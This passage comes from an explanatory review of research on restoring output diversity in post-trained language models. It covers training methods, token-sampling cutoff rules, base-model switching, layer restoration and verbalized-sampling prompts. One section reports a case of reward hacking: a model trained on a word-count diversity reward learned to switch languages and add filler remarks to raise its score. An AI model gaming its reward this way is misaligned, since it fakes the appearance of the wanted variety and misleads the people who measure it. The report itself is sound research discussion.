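5. Two answers can form a pair only if their quality scores are fairly close. The more diverse one becomes the preferred answer.
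6. Standard DPO trains the post-trained model on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity.

Matching the pairs on quality is meant to stop the model from learning that strange answers are good in themselves.

The researchers trained three models on about 5,500 prompts. The table shows the number of distinct answers in ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | DivPO | ReDiPO |
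|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. DivPO again failed to add variety on general prompts. Asking the post-trained models for diverse answers also added much less variety than ReDiPO. This is some of the best evidence in this area that training can increase diversity more than a simple instruction can.

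ReDiPO mostly preserved quality. The clearest loss was in following stated rules, where Llama's score on the IFEval test fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. After ReDiPO, all three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, but the differences are within the margin of error, so the safer conclusion is that ReDiPO didn't make the models less safe. That still matters because the base models complied with 41% to 55% of these requests.

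The rewriting step is a weak point because the post-trained model can turn an unusual idea back into a familiar one. People checked 30 rewritten answers per model and found that the topic survived at least partly in 93% of cases for Olmo 3, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

Samuel and colleagues also retested Chung and colleagues' method on Qwen3-4B. It produced 6.83 distinct answers, compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO. But its IFEval score was 57%, compared with 82% for ReDiPO, and harmful requests succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 7.5%. These results fit with the small quality loss that Chung and colleagues found, since they designed the method for creative writing and judged it on that. But the results suggest that a developer shouldn't apply the method to a general assistant without other training to protect its behaviour.

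### Keeping the spread of topics from pretraining

Springer and colleagues use annotation-anchored training to try to prevent the loss of diversity during SFT. They tag the pretraining text so that the model learns to write tags for things such as topic, location and characters before each passage, and SFT hardly changes how it chooses them. When someone asks for a story, the model might first write "LOCATION:Baghdad", which the user doesn't see, and then a story set there.

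Part of the motivation is that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, using entropy to measure how much the stories varied in features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Having the tuned models brainstorm first did not remove the decline in variety with size. Asking for several stories in one reply removed it only for Llama, where diversity stayed roughly constant across sizes.

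Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In their experiments, models that predicted this data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They also fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After standard SFT, models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories. The number of topics had much less effect on variety in annotation-anchored models.

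The researchers tested the method only on small models because they pretrained the models themselves. The table gives the average entropy of the stories.

| Model size | Base | Standard SFT | Annotation-anchored | Anchored, without writing tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

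The method had its best result in the largest model, where it closed 85% of the gap. It closed 56% in the middle model and 73% in the smallest. Accuracy on general benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of standard SFT. The loss from standard SFT was largest in the middle model, so these three sizes don't clearly repeat the trend found in Qwen and Llama.

The last column shows that when the same trained models skipped the tags, their stories were about as uniform as those of ordinary SFT models. Training preserved variety in how the models chose what to write about, but their stories varied only when they made that choice explicitly at inference time.

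Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone cannot achieve this. But their 1-billion-parameter model without tagged pretraining reached 7.06, about 40% of the way from standard SFT to the full method. A bigger uncertainty is that they stopped after SFT. In Olmo 3's Instruct line, DPO removed most of the variety that better SFT data had restored, and it could do the same here.

Developers may be able to train for diversity before post-training without pretraining a new model. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that continues pretraining an existing base model on varied creative writing, then applies reinforcement learning.

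### Variety that readers wouldn't notice

A model can earn a diversity reward without offering anything new. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in only one answer. In mathematics, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. On open-ended prompts, the model trained with the word-based reward gave 3.59 distinct answers in ten, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. Judges rated the two models' answers about equally good.

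A model rewarded on a common diversity measure could also raise its score by writing less. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Deshpande and colleagues showing that such measures favour short texts. ReDiPO doesn't seem to have benefited from this, since its answers stayed close to their original length.

Measures of meaning are harder to game, but they can still miss similarities in how stories are told. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that the variety of emotional arcs and types of opening in stories still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. DARLING would count stories about a night bus, a bee farm and a glacier as three different ideas, even if all three opened with the weather and moved from grief to acceptance.

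The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. This fits how DARLING works. If the reward model gives slightly higher quality scores to stories with hopeful endings, whatever their setting, then multiplying by a diversity score based on setting does nothing to offset that. A developer could add a reward for varied endings, but would then need to think of every other feature that might lose its variety.

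*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared how successive checkpoints of one model continued human-written stories. Each stage of post-training reduced variation in every aspect of the narrative that the researchers measured, including theme, emotion and style.

### When a different answer is a worse one

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that measuring or encouraging diversity makes no sense without specifying what kind a task calls for. They sort tasks into eight types on this basis. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, while "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should differ in method but not in result. Two riddles should differ in their creative elements, and answers to a request for advice should differ in perspective. Opinions also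 raise the question of which views a model should give and how often, which can't be settled by counting distinct answers.

They tested the idea with 22 people, who judged whether pairs of GPT-4o answers were meaningfully different. Half saw a definition suited to the task and half saw only a general one, but the majority verdicts of the two groups agreed closely (a correlation of 0.90). The researchers then checked how closely automatic measures matched the judgments of the people who had seen the general definition. Language models told what counts as different for the task reached 0.90 to 0.94. Embedding distance reached 0.78, a measure of vocabulary 0.63, and NoveltyBench's classifier 0.60.

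This is a problem for both DARLING and ReDiPO, because their main diversity results come from NoveltyBench. On creative writing alone, the classifier's correlation was 0.66, still below the 0.79 for embedding distance. The study had only 105 pairs, 15 for each type of task, so these correlations could easily change in a larger study. But a rise from 2.56 to 6.00 distinct answers may not mean that a reader would see more than twice as many.

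The argument also applies to training. Suppose a model answers the question about the largest Spanish-speaking country eight times, saying Mexico seven times and Spain once. A reward model gives the right answers 0.9 and, because it doesn't check facts well, gives the wrong one 0.5. Each right answer differs from one of the seven others, so its product is 0.9 × 1/7, or 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so its product is still 0.5, and training would favour it. If a program checked the answers, the wrong answer would get a reward of zero, as it would under Sinha and colleagues' scaling.

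DARLING's training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations in which Jiang and colleagues found thousands of questions with only one good answer. On ArenaHard's general set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1 and plain GRPO 33.9. The gap is about the size of the error on each score, so it may be chance, but it would also be consistent with the diversity reward doing some harm where variety isn't wanted.

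Jain and colleagues apply their remedy at inference. The model first identifies the type of task and is then instructed to produce the matching kind of variety, or none. They report that this increased variety where people want it and kept answers consistent elsewhere. A developer could use the same identification step during training to decide which prompts get a diversity reward and which classifier to use for each.

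## Token sampling and borrowing from the base model

Anyone who runs a model can change how it samples each token, so this is the easiest place to look for variety. The best-known setting is the temperature T, which raises probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them. Slocum and colleagues' version does this to the probabilities of whole answers, but a sampler does it to each token, before it is clear what sort of answer the token will lead to.

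Many unlikely tokens are bad ones, so programs usually cut off the end of the list and rescale the rest. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the shortest run of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least p times as likely as the top one.

Suppose a story begins "The ghost lives in a" and there are five possible next tokens, with the invented probabilities below. With k set to 3, top-p to 0.9 and min-p to 0.1, all three rules keep the first three tokens at temperature 1. Dropping the other two raises the probability of "lighthouse" from 64% to 70%. At temperature 2, the same settings keep three different sets of tokens.

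| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | With top-k | With top-p | With min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 64% | 41% | 52% | 45% | 41% |
| mansion | 16% | 21% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| forest | 11% | 17% | 22% | 19% | 17% |
| of | 6% | 13% | 0 | 14% | 13% |
| submarine | 3% | 9% | 0 | 0 | 9% |

"Of" would ruin the sentence, but any rule that keeps "submarine" must also keep "of", because each rule keeps everything from the top of the list down to a cutoff. The order of the steps also matters, since a program that cut the list at temperature 1 before applying temperature 2 would never write "of" here. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes all three rules as extremely sensitive to temperature and proposes cutting the list where the model's scores drop sharply, a point that temperature doesn't move.

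### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* for sampling at high temperatures, where other samplers tend to produce incoherent text. Min-p's cutoff is stricter when the model gives one token a much higher probability than the rest. They reported that people rated text from min-p above text from top-p for both quality and diversity.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed those ratings, comparing min-p with top-p and plain sampling on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p scored significantly higher in five of the 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They also found that the original analysis had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing ratings and ran a second study,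 in which min-p led only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings. On school mathematics problems, min-p did about as well as the other samplers when each was tried with the same number of settings.

The only result that held up was that min-p produced higher-quality text than plain sampling at temperature 3. This is plausible, since plain sampling at that temperature often picks unlikely tokens. It is a reason to use min-p at very high temperatures, but it isn't evidence that min-p adds variety at ordinary ones.

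The dispute matters here because Jiang and colleagues tested min-p on their open-ended queries. They found that 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and took this as a reason to look for solutions in training. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other samplers.

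### Good tokens ranked below bad ones

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested cutoff rules as a class, using 14 models. They call a token valid if it can still lead to an acceptable answer. To find the valid tokens at a given point in a text, they did the following:

1. They listed the possible next tokens by probability and forced the model to use one of them.
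2. The model finished the text by choosing the likeliest token at every later step.
3. Another language model scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. The forced token counted as valid if all three scores reached 9.

The judge's verdicts matched human ones 81% of the time on 100 texts. A valid token could fail this test because the model finished the text badly, but the results barely changed when the researchers sampled ten endings per token instead.

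In one example, a Qwen model had begun a story with "In". The token ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and led to a sentence about a streetlamp that scored 10. The 508th was a Chinese word, and its continuation scored 5. The 35,007th was "Darth", which led to a story set in Darth Vader's castle that also scored 10. No cutoff can keep "Inebriated" and "Darth" while excluding the Chinese word.

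The researchers call this a failure of order calibration. For every possible cutoff, they measured what share of the kept tokens was valid and what share of the valid continuations was kept. Even the best cutoffs traded one against the other, and the trade-off got worse over three successive tokens. Larger models did slightly better overall, but when four in five of the kept tokens had to be valid, the share of valid continuations kept was low and didn't rise steadily with model size.

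To see how this affects finished answers, they built a filter that allowed only valid tokens for the first two steps. Its answers had an average embedding distance of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for both top-p and plain sampling. Each rule used its most diverse setting that kept validity at 80% or more. The differences are no larger than the spread around each figure (0.11 to 0.15), so they are only moderate evidence, though the filter controlled only two tokens, a very small part of each answer.

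### Too much probability on a few good tokens

The second failure, a failure of shape calibration, can occur even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Models put most of their probability on a few valid tokens and spread the rest over a very long tail. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it nearly always answered Valparaíso, Chile.

Raising the temperature makes the top tokens more equally likely, but it also makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that each step of a text has two good tokens, and that each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it. At temperature 1, the good tokens have 90% and 9% of the probability, and the bad ones share the last 1%. Ten steps allow 1,024 texts made only of good tokens. The model writes one of these 90% of the time, but they are only as varied as an even choice among 21 texts. At temperature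 2, they are as varied as an even choice among about 248, but the model writes one only 35% of the time. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this tradeoff for rankings in which probabilities fall by a constant factor.

They also tested tasks where they knew every valid answer. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state, the ordinary cutoff rules all fell short. A rule given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, produced only valid states and spread them evenly. The model had therefore ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, and the ordinary rules failed because they cut the list in the wrong place. Even this rule fell short when the task was to give random numbers with a limit on their sum.

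### How small losses compound

The paper's main theorem concerns steps at which no cutoff can exclude nearly all the bad tokens without also excluding a fixed share of the valid continuations. If a text has many such steps, any cutoff rule that keeps most finished texts valid can produce only a small share of the valid texts, and this share shrinks exponentially with their number. Loosening the cutoffs doesn't avoid this, because the risk of a bad token accumulates over the steps. If nine texts in ten must be valid, at most ten steps can each have a 1% chance of a bad token, and the rule has to be stricter at all the others.

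For example, if a rule keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each step, about 0.5% of the valid sequences remain after 50 steps (0.9^50) and about 0.003% after 100.

The theorem covers every rule that keeps the top of a ranked list, including min-k and rules that choose a new cutoff at each token. It doesn't cover prompting, which changes the list, or planning, where the model chooses a subject before it starts to write. It also doesn't cover drawing many answers and discarding the bad ones. The theorem assumes that a text has many of these difficult steps, but the researchers measured only three in a row.

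Losing 99.5% of the valid texts also doesn't mean losing 99.5% of the ideas. With two valid tokens at each of 50 steps, the remaining 0.5% would still be almost six trillion texts, and a story about Darth Vader doesn't have to begin "In Darth". A rare token doesn't guarantee an unusual story either. Two of the paper's 11 example stories, which start with tokens ranked 10,002nd and 42,273rd, still have a character called Elara, one of the names that Hamilton and Mimno found so often. The theorem is a good reason not to expect much from another cutoff rule, but a much weaker reason to give up on recovering diversity at inference.

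### Switching between two models

A sampler could do better with information besides the ranking. The base model is one possible source, since it still gives varied answers. Wang and colleagues use it in BACo, a method in which the base model and its post-trained version take turns generating a single answer.

The post-trained model writes the first token. After each complete word, a simple program called a router chooses which model writes next. The best router has the post-trained model write punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, it uses the base model if that model's most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, since several words might then fit. Raising the threshold means the base model writes more of the text. The answer can end only where the post-trained model would most likely end it.

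A simpler version of the router shows the effect. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the post-trained model alone wrote about Lily and Max, and the base model alone wrote about Mary and Spot. At a threshold of 0.1, the two models together wrote a complete story about Sarah and Max. At 0.6 and 0.9, they wrote about Mary and Spot, but the story ended too early, which is a known problem with high thresholds.

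To compare methods, Wang and colleagues varied each one's settings, plotted diversity against quality and measured the area under the curve on a scale from 0 to 1. BACo averaged 0.403 over many pairs of measures, while the post-trained model at different temperatures averaged 0.186. Nudging, an earlier method that also combines the two models, averaged 0.261.

The base model seems to matter more than the router. On one set of prompts, the best router scored 0.474 and switching between models at random scored 0.451, although the gap was wider for diversity of meaning. A pair of post-trained models scored 0.014. Nudging, another way to combine the models, scored higher than BACo with Olmo 2 models, and also on long stories when the measure was diversity of meaning.

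In a small human study, four students judged BACo's answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons on short prompts and 64% on real conversations. They also rated the quality of its answers to the short prompts at 4.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 for the post-trained model. But the researchers chose settings that gave both systems similar automatic quality scores. In the printed example, this meant running the post-trained model at a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three emails turn into gibberish. The ratings are good evidence that BACo is a better source of variety than a high temperature, but they don't show that it writes better than the post-trained model does at normal settings.

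Wang and colleagues also ran BACo on Jiang and colleagues' queries with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. At equal quality, 15% of BACo's answers had a similarity below 0.6, which the paper counts as diverse, compared with 8% for min-p. This supports Schaeffer's point that min-p's failure doesn't mean inference-time methods fail in general, though most of BACo's answers were still very similar.

BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer, compared with 9.8 for the post-trained model alone, and used about twice as much memory. It also requires access to the base model, which many companies don't release. The safety risk that Wang and colleagues see in training for diversity also applies to BACo, because base models comply with many harmful requests. They recommend running BACo with standard content filters.

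### Putting old layers back

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) instead combine the two models permanently. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The base and post-trained models have the same layer structure, so a layer from one fits into the other. Their method, selective layer restoration, replaces a block of neighbouring layers in the post-trained model with the corresponding layers from the base model.

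To choose the block, they used 40 simple prompts, such as a request for a random integer from 0 to 5. For every possible block, they computed how much probability the combined model gave to valid answers and how evenly it spread that probability. They chose the block with the most even spread among those that gave valid answers at least 90% as much probability as the post-trained model did. The search took 30 minutes to an hour on one graphics processor. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the chosen block was six layers in the middle of the stack.

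Blocks chosen on random digits and letters also increased diversity on real tasks. Across jokes, poems and stories from three models, embedding distance rose by an average of 42.5%, while a judge model's quality scores fell by 2.1%. Averaging the two models' weights in every layer increased diversity less (27.3%) and reduced quality more (6.0%).

The gains were larger on questions with many correct answers. The Llama model answered each of 40 such questions 128 times. Restoration raised the share of known correct answers that it gave at least once from 20% to 46%, while the share of its answers that were correct fell only from 98.6% to 96.8%. When asked to name a US national park, the post-trained model said Yellowstone in all eight printed examples, and the restored model named eight different parks. Raising the post-trained model's temperature to 1.5 increased its share of known answers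 only to 33%. Combining restoration with the higher temperature increased it to 62%, and restoration also worked well with prompts that ask for a list.

The restored Llama solved 95% of a set of mathematics problems within 64 attempts, compared with 66% for the post-trained model. But Zhang and colleagues had selected problems that the post-trained model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. Almost any change to a model would help on problems chosen this way, so the result doesn't show that restoration improves mathematical performance in general. On the same problems, restoration did help more than averaging the weights.

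The choice of layers seems to matter. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack barely increased diversity, and restoring them at the end often made answers less accurate. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is hard to interpret, however, because the paper gives layers 12 to 27 as the chosen block. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so these are also the last 16 layers. Yet the paper reports 98% of answers correct for one block and 70% for the other, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

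Selective layer restoration changes a model's weights without training, so it is neither a new training objective nor purely an inference method. It needs no examples or rewards. The resulting model gives every user more variety by default, and a user who wants the old behaviour has to load the old model. The method adds no computation per answer, but only someone with both sets of weights can use it to build a model, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

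This result is also consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse in diversity after post-training lies in the weights. But if restoring six of the base model's layers is enough to bring seven other national parks back into the answers, the remaining post-trained layers can still use the base model's variety.

### Spacing the draws evenly

Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, changes how several answers are sampled jointly, without changing the model's weights or probabilities. If the possible next tokens are slices of a wheel, each as wide as its probability, ordinary sampling spins a separate pointer for each answer. Arithmetic sampling, an earlier method, fixes the pointers at equal distances and spins them as a group. Each pointer is still equally likely to stop anywhere, so any single answer has the same distribution as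 under ordinary sampling.

In the ghost story at temperature 1, three independent draws would all give "lighthouse" 26% of the time. Three evenly spaced pointers can't all land on "lighthouse", because its slice covers less than two-thirds of the wheel.

Sato modifies arithmetic sampling by rearranging the slices so that tokens with similar meanings sit next to each other. When a small model had to name a day when people call home, the original method produced answers that began "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween". With the new order, they began "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother". Finding the order takes up to four minutes per model, and the sampling then adds about two microseconds per token.

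Sato tested this method on ProtoQA, which scores a model by how many of people's common answers to a question it covers. With three answers per question, the method covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more than independent sampling. Nearly all of the gain came from the even spacing, since the new order added at most 0.33 points.

The method escapes the trade-off between validity and diversity, as the paper's title claims. It cuts nothing off, so the theorem about cutoffs doesn't apply, and average answer quality stays the same. But it can't make a rare answer more common. If a model gives one answer 97% of the time, three draws all match 91% of the time, whether they are independent or evenly spaced. Sato proves that an answer with a probability of 1% is certain to appear in 100 evenly spaced draws, compared with a 63% chance in 100 independent draws. For an answer with a probability of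 one in a million, that guarantee requires a million draws. Even spacing therefore helps most when a model still has several fairly likely answers, which makes it a natural addition to a method such as layer restoration.

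## Verbalized sampling: asking for several answers with probabilities

Sampling rules work with the probabilities a model produces for a given prompt, but changing the prompt can change those probabilities. Users can change the prompt even when a company keeps the model's weights secret. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a prompt that asks for several answers at once, each with a stated probability. They also proposed that the training data is one cause of diversity collapse.

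### Why raters might favour familiar answers

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of its familiarity, and write the learned reward as

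R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here R_true is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and the base model serves as the reference model. The best possible model under the standard objective is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is the same as π_ref(y)^(α/β), substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

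Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1. Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is four times β, so γ is 5. The fifth powers are 0.078 and 0.010, which become 0.88 and 0.12 when rescaled to sum to 1. With an unbiased reward, the probabilities would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its advantage in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other preference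 datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable, and this method would count that as bias. Most of the other datasets had no correctness ratings to control for, and in one of them the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests, as a related explanation, that reward models may favour the writing styles of the model families that supplied much of their training data.

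The estimates of α also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.0057 per unit of the total, which makes γ about 1.06 at β = 0.1, rather than 6.7. This can still matter, because long texts differ enormously in probability. If the reference model assigns one of two 100-token answers 22,000 times the probability of the other, the bias multiplies that ratio by 1.8 at β = 0.1 and by about 300 at β = 0.01. Under these assumptions, the effect is real but much weaker than the example with two jokes suggests.

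A bias in preference data also cannot explain the variety lost before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding distance between poems written by 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models. With a plain prompt, the distance fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came at the SFT stage, where typicality bias could have acted only through the choice of example answers.

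### Why a list can be varied when a single answer isn't

The standard prompt tells the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give each a numeric probability. Another version asks for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. An earlier version of the paper *Verbalized Sampling* shows five separate replies to a request for a coffee joke, all with the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. The verbalized sampling prompt produced five different jokes, including one about sad coffee, "Depresso", with a stated probability of 0.10.

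A collapsed model gives the most likely reply to each prompt, so a request for one joke gets the most likely joke. A request for five gets the most likely list, which will probably contain different jokes because few lists in the training text repeat the same joke five times. The model also has the first joke in its context when it writes the second, which makes a repeat less likely.

Zhang and colleagues give a formal argument for including probabilities. They assume that a collapsed model always returns the same list. Picking at random from a plain list of different jokes gives each joke an equal chance. If the list includes probabilities, software can pick each joke at its stated rate, which could reproduce the base model's distribution. But the proof shows only that such a list could contain the right probabilities, not that a model would write them, and an exact match would require listing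 every possible answer.

A plain list can also reflect unequal probabilities if items can repeat. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o to sample from five options with unequal probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results' distance from the target probabilities was 0.50 when each call returned one sample and 0.01 when each call returned a list of ten.

### How much the probabilities add to a plain list

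Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt. When they asked for a list, each call requested five answers. The table shows averages over nine models for poems and stories, and ten for jokes. Diversity is embedding distance as a percentage, and the figures in brackets are quality scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task | One answer per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
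|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (61.9) | 18.3 (61.2) | 21.9 (61.0) |
| Stories | 22.3 (59.7) | 29.6 (56.9) | 34.7 (56.5) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (84.0) | 57.5 (83.9) | 62.5 (82.8) |

The full method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests did, but between 59% and 85% of that gain came from asking for a list. Quality fell slightly on average, mostly for stories. A variant that has the model reason before writing the list did better on poems, with an average diversity of 25.8 and a quality score of 64.7. But GPT-4.1's quality score fell from 68.6 to 60.5 with this variant.

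For the opening "Without a goodbye," the printed examples from a plain prompt are three stories about a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Those from the new prompt are about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

People also noticed the extra variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the diversity of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the ratings were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the probabilities added little there. The ratings for each task covered only ten topics and one model.

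The test used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". Asking for one answer 100 times produced 10% of the known answers on average. Asking for plain lists produced 64%, and asking for lists with probabilities produced 67%. Asking for further lists in the same conversation raised this to 71%. About 96% of the answers were correct with any list prompt, compared with nearly 100% for single requests.

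The dialogue test used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to charity. Models played the person being persuaded. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and software picked one. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. It averaged 0.39 for single replies, 0.29 for plain lists and 0.20 for the better version of their method, which picked among the replies at random and ignored the stated probabilities. A version that used the probabilities had a gap of 0.25, though it also fixed the number of replies at five.

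A model can match the spread of donations without accurately predicting what each person would give. The average error for individual dialogues fell only from 0.65 to 0.63. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the human conversations, had a gap of 0.12 and an error of 0.61. When suitable human data exist, training a small model on them can therefore work better than prompting most large ones.

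The method didn't noticeably damage accuracy or safety. On 300 factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was right 33% of the time, compared with 31% for a single request. Six models refused 97.5% of harmful requests with the method and 98.2% with the ordinary prompt, a difference smaller than the variation between models.

### Larger models and the diversity of the base model

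The Tulu 3 models provide the best evidence that diversity survives preference tuning. With verbalized sampling, the diversity of their poems stayed at around 30% through every stage after SFT. After DPO, they retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity with this method, compared with 23.8% with a plain prompt. A different prompt could therefore recover most of the diversity that DPO seemed to remove.

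Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. They compared only two pairs of models, and the larger model didn't always gain more. On poems, the standard prompt raised diversity by 14.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.2 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 4.6 for GPT-4.1 and 6.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 clearly gained more than GPT-4.1-mini only when the prompt also asked for reasoning.

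A larger gain can also coexist with less total variety. This could reconcile the claim with the decline in variety that Springer and colleagues found in larger Qwen models, though their prompts didn't ask for probabilities.

### Asking for every answer

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalized sampling against the simpler request "List all the possible answers you can think of." Its measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set and divides by the highest total possible for a set of that size. For questions with a fixed list of correct answers, the measure is the share of those answers found.

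They tested each request in two formats, with and without asking for probabilities. The first format added a sentence to the user's question. The second used a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) based on Zhang and colleagues' wording, but it asked for all possible responses instead of five. The table shows diversity coverage as a percentage, for 50 answers to the fixed questions and 200 answers to the open ones.

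| Model and questions | Added sentence | Added sentence, probabilities | System prompt | System prompt, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fixed | 88.6 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o, fixed | 89.8 | 84.3 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Llama 8B, open | 26.1 | 23.8 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, open | 24.8 | 19.6 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling is about as good as their plain request, or worse. Their added sentence without probabilities beat the system prompt with probabilities in all four rows. But asking for probabilities helped every time within the system-prompt format, though only slightly in three cases, and usually hurt with the added sentence. The format seems to matter more than the probabilities, though two models are too few to establish a general rule.

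Asking for a long list can make the answers worse and shorter. On prompts from real conversations, with a model chosen at random for each prompt, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers gave 27.8 distinct answers but lowered the quality to 3.7. Answers later in a list were worse, and on another set of prompts the listed answers were about two-thirds shorter. Short answers are fine for book titles, but a user who wants full stories might get outlines.

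The paper is mainly about choosing the best model for each prompt. Among 18 open models, the best single one had a diversity coverage of 23.8%, while choosing the best model for every prompt with hindsight would have given 33.0%. A router, a small classifier trained to predict which model to use, reached 26.3%, but its gain was not statistically significant on a different set of prompts. It also took two to three times as long per prompt as the best single model, because it often chose larger models.

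That single model was an Olmo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was about 3 out of 10. A high coverage score can therefore come from many mediocre answers, which may not suit someone who has to read them all.

### What the stated probabilities mean

Zhang and colleagues' best evidence that the probabilities are informative comes from a test on US states. They had Claude 4 Sonnet list every state with a probability and averaged the results of ten trials. They then compared the averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of web text that stands in for the model's unknown training data. The KL divergence between the two was 0.12, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that gives every state equal weight. The model's probabilities seem to roughly match how often people write about each state.

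For stories, though, a stated probability of 0.12 can't be literally true, because almost any particular story has a probability very close to zero. At best, the number describes how common that kind of story is. The numbers may still work as instructions, since asking for lower-probability answers generally made poems, stories and jokes more diverse. On questions with many correct answers, asking for very low probabilities also made more of the answers wrong.

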